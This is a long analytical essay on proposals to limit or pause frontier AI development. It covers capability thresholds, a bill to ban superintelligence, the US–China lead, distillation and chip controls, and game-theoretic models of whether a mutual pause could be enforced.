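Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, they argue that people must stay in control of the future, and that even a system that shared human aims might escape control if it became far more capable than people could understand. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people could still monitor the models, which OpenAI has found harder to do as models become more capable.

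OpenAI expects shared standards to let companies take more precautions without losing ground to rivals. But *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from InfoCom, points out that OpenAI's statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. An agreement among companies to cap the capability of their products would be closer to what the California plaintiffs allege than anything the executives did in September. The proposal therefore needs a government to punish cheating and make the agreement legal.

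The limits would also need a reliable measure. OpenAI proposes to combine other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives the actual pieces of the text probabilities p₁ to p_N as it reads them in order, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces of text, so lower is better. But laboratories divide text into pieces differently, so two models that predict a text equally well can have different perplexities. Suppose the sum of −ln p over the whole text is 2,000 for both models. If one divides the text into 1,000 pieces, its perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. If the other divides it into 1,250 pieces, its perplexity is e^1.6 ≈ 5.0. Regulators could correct for this difference by dividing the sum by the number of characters instead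 of pieces, but they would still need the same test text and honest measurements.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from internal code. A limit based mainly on perplexity would push companies towards methods that make models more capable without improving the score. Amodei nonetheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard, so OpenAI and Anthropic agree on at least part of what a rule would need.

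### The bill to ban superintelligence

Besides the permanent ban, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a new cabinet-level department. Advanced development would be paused until the department was running and had set up rules and model reviews. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and approval before each release. Casar says the bill would also ban recursive self-improvement and models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons.

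Besides fines, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. These penalties would deter executives who might treat even a very large fine as a business expense, though their effect, like that of fines, depends on the chance of detection.

The sponsors' definition of superintelligence may cover too much. Their summary includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI already claims that its models have begun the age of AGI, and a regulator who took such claims seriously might conclude that the ban covered products on sale today. Casar promises that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", so the sponsors evidently intend a narrower ban.

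The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could build the department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. At a similar speed, the pause would last about two and a half years. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by delaying the department's budget, but the companies would have a strong reason to want the department to succeed.

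### What one company could begin alone

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, suggests a much smaller start. It asks who inside a company can stop a dangerous project, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer must include a responsible person's name, a date, a number others can measure, and either evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop or an admission that nobody has.

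They propose that companies record a named person for every consequential decision, accept a supervisor with authority to stop work, and publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If a company built a successor in 60 days but needed 90 to check it, anyone could see that it was building systems faster than it could check them. The published times could also help an agency decide how long Amodei's waiting period should be.

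Under the plan, a laboratory would first publish its arrangements, which it could do immediately without anyone's consent. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop the laboratory, and eventually a law would make the arrangements permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older safeguards, from referees to stock-exchange trading halts, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging, but such a list probably leaves out single rules that led to nothing more.

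Publication would be easy because a laboratory would not have to slow down or reveal what its models can do. For the same reason, rivals could not learn from publication alone whether the laboratory was training a new model, which they would need to know before pausing. Its main use would be to give someone the authority to carry out a pause if a contract or law later required one.

### Whom the rules would protect

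David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that state regulation was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to regulate it in the industry's interest. Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. A legal department that costs $50 million a year would take about seven hours of revenue at Anthropic's recent rate, but six months of revenue at a start-up that takes in $100 million a year.

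Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. He argues, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, that established laboratories can afford many lawyers, so they will write the rules and shut out new competitors. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would control AI.

This suspicion has historical support. The economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that large steam-powered mills benefited from the English Factory Act of 1833 because it hurt water-powered rivals, which needed long hours to make up for days when the rivers ran low. But the law also limited children's hours, so a rule can serve its stated purpose as well as the interests of the companies that asked for it.

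The exemption for smaller companies partly addresses the complaint, since Argil would not have to comply unless it became a frontier developer. By then it would be spending so much on chips that legal costs would have little effect on its ability to compete. Capability thresholds might even hurt the leaders by letting followers catch up. A requirement for official approval is more worrying, since an agency that knows the established companies well may be slower to trust a newcomer. President Trump has the opposite worry, asking why industry leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ChinaTechNews. Regulation might ruin the leaders or protect them, depending on how strict it is.

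Other critics think the companies will shape the rules to be too weak. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Westover and Sheffield fear that companies would continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval".

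In his essay, Amodei rejects several features that would make a weak law useful to Anthropic. He says federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. That contradicts the October draft, so the essay is poor evidence of what Anthropic will lobby for. Bullock proposes a better test, which is to write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

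### Prospects in Congress

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. The Casar–Sanders bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on even milder measures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Any bill not passed by the end of the current Congress in January 2027 will lapse. Amodei's principles are not yet a bill, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a chilly reception for them outside Anthropic.

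More modest bills have support from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills. These two acts would give the government some of the powers it would need to enforce an industry-wide pause, though neither would impose one.

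Common Dreams describes the November midterm elections as a landslide for the Democrats, several of whose leaders have called for sweeping regulation. The new Congress may therefore be more receptive to this, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He has rejected the recent calls for regulation, but his administration has used its own powers to hold back new models. The advocacy group ARI complained in the summer that the administration was doing so regularly and on unspecified criteria. His opposition to a general law therefore does not extend to all government control of AI companies.

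States can act on their own, and three have passed laws about frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI. A large state can influence the whole industry because few developers would give up their customers there. But these laws mainly require developers to plan for risks and disclose what they do, so a company can obey all of them and still train its next model as fast as it likes.

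## Whether one country can slow down and keep its lead

A law that bound every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. In January 2026 Amodei gave this as the reason AI companies could not slow down, saying that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace (Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026)). By September he thought they could slow down, but only by as much as the American lead, because beyond that Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead.

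American officials mostly reject even a limited slowdown. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead.

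Under Amodei's condition, the United States can delay its own progress only by as much as its lead. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its former speed, while China continues at full speed. The lead then lasts L/(1 − v) months. If L is 7, the lead lasts 7 months with a complete stop, 14 at half speed, and 35 at 80% speed. In each case, the United States has delayed its own progress by seven months when China catches up. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is more than a seven-month lead allows.

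### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. This gap is how long ago the American frontier reached the best Chinese model's current score. The blogger scaling01 calls it the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Amodei's budget depends on the forward-looking gap, which is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future chips, staff and methods.

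A single release can change estimates of the American lead considerably. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so well in some rankings that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested the lead had collapsed. A joint American and British assessment then found Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. By late November the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could widen to nine months, but Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind.

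Another popular figure makes the gap look tiny. War on the Rocks reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, down from 17% in 2023. Arena rates models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which on a chess-style rating scale means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That difference matters to a company selling a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of which model could do harder research.

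Release dates may also understate the lead, because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven, which makes nine. But the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trail by only about four months. A government planning a slowdown would not know whether its lead was closer to four months or nine.

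### Drafting

The budget also assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk disputes this, comparing Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who drafts, or rides close behind another to meet less wind and keep up with less effort. If the comparison holds, Chinese laboratories will lose some speed when American ones slow down.

The best-known form of drafting is distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in Senate committee testimony as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months of 2026.

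Followers have other advantages too. They can buy training tasks and datasets months later at a fraction of the price, adopt methods that others have already paid to test, and learn from papers, gossip and theft. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

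ChinaTalk takes its main estimate of drafting from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The institute calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI observes.

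The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The institute based its distillation figure partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, and ChinaTalk admits that such evidence is scarce. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. But ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together save Chinese laboratories more than 6.5 months, and it thinks the true lead is nine months. These two estimates imply that Chinese laboratories would be more than 15 months behind without drafting, which is further than the difference in compute predicts. Either something besides compute is holding them back or one of the estimates is too high.

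The ratio of 16 to 1 is also uncertain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about 5 to 1. If capability rises by equal steps each time compute doubles, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and each doubling is worth 13/4, or 3.25, months. A ratio of 5.3 would then predict a lead of just under eight months, close enough to the seven-month gap that drafting would hardly be needed to explain it. The institute's ratio is probably the better guide, because the Federal Reserve's figures cover each country's whole capacity, much of which no frontier laboratory uses, but the case for drafting depends heavily on that ratio.

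### Using less compute

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States could slow down. In one, laboratories accept limits on their compute or on their use of AI to automate research. The rule of 3.25 months per doubling gives a rough idea of how much a limit on compute would reduce the American lead. This table shows the gaps that would eventually result if China's compute stayed the same.

| Compute that US laboratories keep | Advantage over China | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
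|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The United States would lose between about a quarter and a half of its present lead if it gave up half the compute. The smaller loss seems more likely, because a follower has less to copy from a leader who is only just ahead. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

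Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI, could undermine a lead based on compute. Evidence for the relation between compute and capability comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. If American laboratories stopped using AI to automate research and Chinese laboratories did not, the Chinese might improve faster with much less compute. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax already claims to have a model that helped with its own training. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply only to American developers at first, so it would be safest for the United States while Chinese models were still too weak to do much of the research themselves.

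### Holding models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American laboratories go on building at full speed but test each model for an extra six months before releasing it. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait six months longer for new models to copy. The more that wait slows them down, the less of its lead the United States would lose. The following figures start from a seven-month lead and leave out the time laboratories already hold models back.

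| Progress Chinese laboratories lose | Gap behind the best model inside a US laboratory | Gap behind the best US model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |

If Chinese laboratories were set back the full six months, American companies would keep their lead in the market and nearly double it inside their laboratories. Even if Chinese laboratories lost no time, the United States would have models seven months ahead for its own research and defence, though Chinese rivals could match most of what its companies sold. Delaying release therefore puts a national lead at much less risk than delaying training, but it does little to slow the development of frontier models.

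A full stop is a harder case than either of ChinaTalk's scenarios. At their present speed, Chinese laboratories would catch up in about seven months. Without help from American work, they would need about 13 months, because their own compute should leave them that far behind. They could still learn from the American models already on sale, so the actual time is probably in between. On these estimates, the United States could stop alone for six months and still be slightly ahead, but after two years it would almost certainly be behind, unless China's supply of chips had collapsed.

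Many safety rules would barely reduce a country's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes several as relatively cheap, including protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure.

### Measures against copying

The estimates of drafting may already be out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of the reasoning their models produce before answering, because that reasoning makes especially good training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation, and may lose 5–7% of its revenue because of its measures against distillation.

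Anthropic expects attackers to get around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because the customer can see each step when a model edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. A Chinese laboratory can also check copied code by running it. Chinese firms seem to have noticed this, since MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, focused on coding.

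Stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models would increase the American lead, giving the United States more time to slow down. But Chinese laboratories would also depend less on American models, so they would slow less when American laboratories slowed or delayed a release. ChinaTalk's argument about delays therefore applies only while Chinese laboratories are copying American models.

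### Chips

Export controls are the other way to lengthen the lead. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that rents a Chinese company access to more than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models.

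The six months in the title refer to a lead in compute, and the lead in capability would grow by less. If Chinese laboratories lost a third of their usable compute, the American compute advantage would rise from 16 to 1 to 24 to 1, which would add about two months to the capability lead at 3.25 months per doubling. The Institute for Progress attributes nearly a quarter of China's total compute supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggling, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the United States cut off both, the gain would be about three months. If it also ended distillation, the whole lead would be about 16 months. That is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic claims closing these loopholes could lock in, and it would be long enough to allow at least one of the extra years Amodei wants.

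That much success is unlikely. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and officials will decide case by case. The rule doesn't yet cover Chinese firms renting chips inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. Middlemen may find capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan, and many of Nvidia's H200 chips are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. China can also retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons need, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out.

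The rule seems to have had some effect already. Zhipu's next flagship model missed its expected November release and may not appear until 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that if the company lost all access to foreign computing, its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese-made chips can sustain long training runs.

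Controls may therefore be most useful for a slowdown in the next year or two. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chips, and it has already discouraged imports of the H200 to help its chip industry. Lennart Heim adds in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that controls are better at limiting how much AI a country can use than at preventing it from training one good model. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but on Epoch AI's measure they stayed at least four months behind.

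### Independent Chinese research

The main objection to ChinaTalk's analysis is that Chinese laboratories might keep up without help. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and denies that distillation was responsible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress about several original Chinese designs, including a DeepSeek method that makes models cheaper to run on long texts and that other Chinese laboratories have adopted.

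ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect Chinese researchers to find better methods faster. When they do publish one, American laboratories can use it too. This is plausible on average, but a slowdown lasting years would give Chinese laboratories more time to find a better method first, and an American laboratory under a limit could not use that method as fully as it could today.

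Some Chinese executives already want to stop following American laboratories. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could help ByteDance close the gap with its leading competitors but would hardly allow it to overtake them. If other Chinese laboratories do the same, they may fall further behind at first and then be less affected by what American laboratories do. A long American slowdown would encourage this change because they would have less to copy.

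### Customers, researchers and national power

An American slowdown might also send customers to China. Chinese models have already attracted many price-conscious buyers, and a long delay in new American models would probably attract more. ChinaTalk accepts that American laboratories would lose money but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese laboratories. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so a customer could use one on an American company's servers without paying the laboratory that trained it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The Chinese companies would need to earn much more from the lost American sales to fund a much faster Chinese programme, and they would still need a source of chips.

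Researchers seem less likely to leave. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. But American laboratories offered the most interesting work as well as the best pay in those years, and researchers who were no longer allowed to train frontier models might be more willing to leave.

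A lead in AI models is also only one part of national power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei hasn't shown how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) finds that the United States leads in software and large models, while China leads in physical AI such as robots.

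People draw opposite conclusions from this. If AI models are a small part of national power, a country that slows down and falls a few months behind loses little. But if China is stronger in manufacturing and electricity, the United States may feel that it can't risk losing one of its few advantages.

### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that almost no lead would end fears of the second kind. In Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable about slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei says the lead should be "as large as possible". Some ways to enlarge it, such as faster recursive self-improvement, would speed up the AI development that a slowdown is meant to restrain.

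Qian examines six beliefs that make China seem to be catching up. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she says that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that electricity can't make up for missing chips. People also credit China's surveillance with giving it more data, but laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. She concludes that anxiety about losing is a bigger obstacle to an American slowdown than the gap itself.

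That anxiety predates today's models. In 2021, a US commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. More recently, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Someone who reasons this way will never consider a lead large enough to slow down, because each additional month would still count.

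But wanting a margin can be rational. Estimates of the lead range from about four months to nine, so a government that gave up seven months might find that its lead had been shorter than that. The loss could also be permanent if the first country to automate AI research pulled away from the rest. Qian's argument does show that a government has to decide beforehand how much of its lead it will give up, and for what. A three-month stop needs a lead of more than three months plus a margin for error, which one can check, unlike the condition of being "further ahead."

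### How the slowdown looks from China

Chinese commentators quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times saw Amodei's call to slow down and the US government's refusal as two versions of one policy to contain China. The telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The trade researcher Li Yong called the talk of runaway risks an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

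Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down was wrong, since OpenAI had already done so that summer and did so again within two weeks. There is more evidence for the suspicion of containment. Amodei called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay that proposed the slowdown, and in November he again combined safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". He sees the controls as a way for the US to slow down without losing its lead. A reader in Beijing could reasonably notice that American companies, but not Chinese ones, would choose how far to slow down under this plan.

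Trump's position on chips is looser than Amodei's, although he is far more hostile to a slowdown. His administration restricts the most advanced chips but has been willing to allow sales of the H200 to China, and until November it had avoided cracking down on computing rented in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for easier sales as a way to tie other countries to American technology. In Chinese accounts, American rules on chips and copying mainly protect American dominance. An article from Fudan University, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft and a threat to national security.

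Commentary in a state newspaper is not conclusive evidence of what the Chinese government would do if American laboratories slowed down. Asked about the American debate in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. He did not say whether China would slow down too. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and author, rejects the idea that China would race ahead and win if the United States slowed, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. But Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, showed little sign of slowing down last summer. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

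## What a pause between rival states would need

A joint pause could last much longer than a pause by one country, because it would preserve the gap between the rivals. A country that paused alone would stay ahead only until its rival caught up. For a joint pause to work, each state would have to prefer it to a race and be able to detect cheating by the other in time to respond.

### When a moratorium serves both states

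*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and still wins has no chance of causing one. Pausing in this model therefore means reaching superintelligence later and safely, which is a generous assumption about what a pause would achieve.

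A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If its rival is pausing, it does best to pause too when

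C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

A mutual pause is stable if C is high enough for both states. The laggard's threshold is the higher one, because its rival is more likely to win. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed if the states are level | C needed if one leads by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
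| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers the threshold because the loser keeps more if the race ends safely, so each state has less reason to gamble. More uncertainty (a higher σ) also lowers it, because cutting corners adds less to a state's chance of winning. If the states are level, racing against a pausing rival raises that chance from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2.

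In the paper's formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how easily luck can overturn a lead. The paper instead describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. The model does not cover governments that doubt superintelligence is possible, which would have less to gain from racing but also less to fear from it.

These thresholds are fairly low for a catastrophe that might include extinction. In the first row, a government whose country is level with its rival has to think the gap between losing and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. However, a mutual race also stays stable in that row until C reaches about 8.9, so over a wide range the states are in a stag hunt and need to trust each other. The laggard is harder to persuade than the frontrunner, so China would probably need more convincing than the United States.

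The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes several countries founded afterwards. This is weak evidence about the two governments that matter most, because the polls are mainly of Americans, the institutes do not limit development, and none of it shows what China's leaders believe. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

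### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the possibility of cheating. Suppose that both countries have agreed to pause and the follower secretly carries on. It advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from what the leader has already done, at a speed δG that is proportional to the gap, G. The gap therefore shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower catches up after

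T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ months,

where G₀ is the gap at the start. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures of a six-month lead and a catch-up time of about twelve months. At constant speeds, these imply that δ is about 0.13 and δG₀/a about 3.9, so roughly 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's work. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because there is less and less to learn from a leader that has stopped.

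During the pause the visible gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. If compute again doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, a doubles every year. By the formula, a secret project would then catch up in about 8.2 months if it began one year into the pause, and in 5.1 months if it began after two years. Gan's full calculation, in which research also speeds up as models improve, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. The leader would have about half as long to respond as it had at the start, even if neither country had cheated until then. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

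To work out whether an agreement could survive this, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race. A cheat whose rival finds out in time ends up in the race. If q is the probability of that, cheating does not pay when

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

or when q is at least 32%. If inspectors would discover a violation at an average rate of m times a month, the probability that they do so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m has to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to it than racing, so it will not pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

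| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Discoveries per month needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when its payoff falls below 1, the payoff each country would get from racing. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could last for 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign one. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. If the countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research and could verify this, it would last 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

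Agreements are harder to police when the rivals are more alike. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. American chip controls might therefore make a pause easier to enforce. But Chinese commentators see the controls as containment, and China may be less willing to agree to a pause because of them.

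Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, and other assumptions give quite different results. The minimum level of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would require six times as much monitoring, and at the cost Gan assumes, neither country would pay for that even on the first day.

The leader's threat to restart if its rival cheats may also not be believable. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of danger, a leader that discovered cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Safety research eventually makes the threat believable, and an agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

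Gan also assumes that a follower has won once it passes the leader's frozen position, which makes the agreement look more fragile than it might be. In the same calculation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits three years still reaches the final milestone after the leader, because the leader is much faster once it restarts. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example in a war.

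### Applying the test to Plan A

The agreement in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would need to last much longer than the one in Gan's example. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute and makes its research transparent. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited ones.

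If the pause began in January 2035 and Gan's figures applied, cooperation would stop being worthwhile in the summer of 2036, more than three years before the pause was due to end. By January 2039 the follower's research would be 16 times as fast as at the start, and the simple formula gives a catch-up time of less than two months, falling to about one month near the end of the pause. For the agreement to last that long, monitoring would have to cost only about a seventh of what Gan assumes.

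Plan A makes this worse by pausing at a higher level of capability than Gan's example, which stops AI when it can automate machine-learning engineering, well before it matches the best scientists. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model speeds up work on the next, so the higher the level at which countries pause, the less time a cheater needs to make any further advance.

On the other hand, the plan leaves about six years between the agreement and the pause, which the countries could use to make monitoring cheaper. Compute may also grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Doubling every six months for five years would multiply it by 1,024, and that much compute would be hard to build or power. If a treaty stopped countries from adding chips that a secret project could use, the catch-up time would stay close to twelve months unless researchers found better methods.

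### Counting chips and watching data centres

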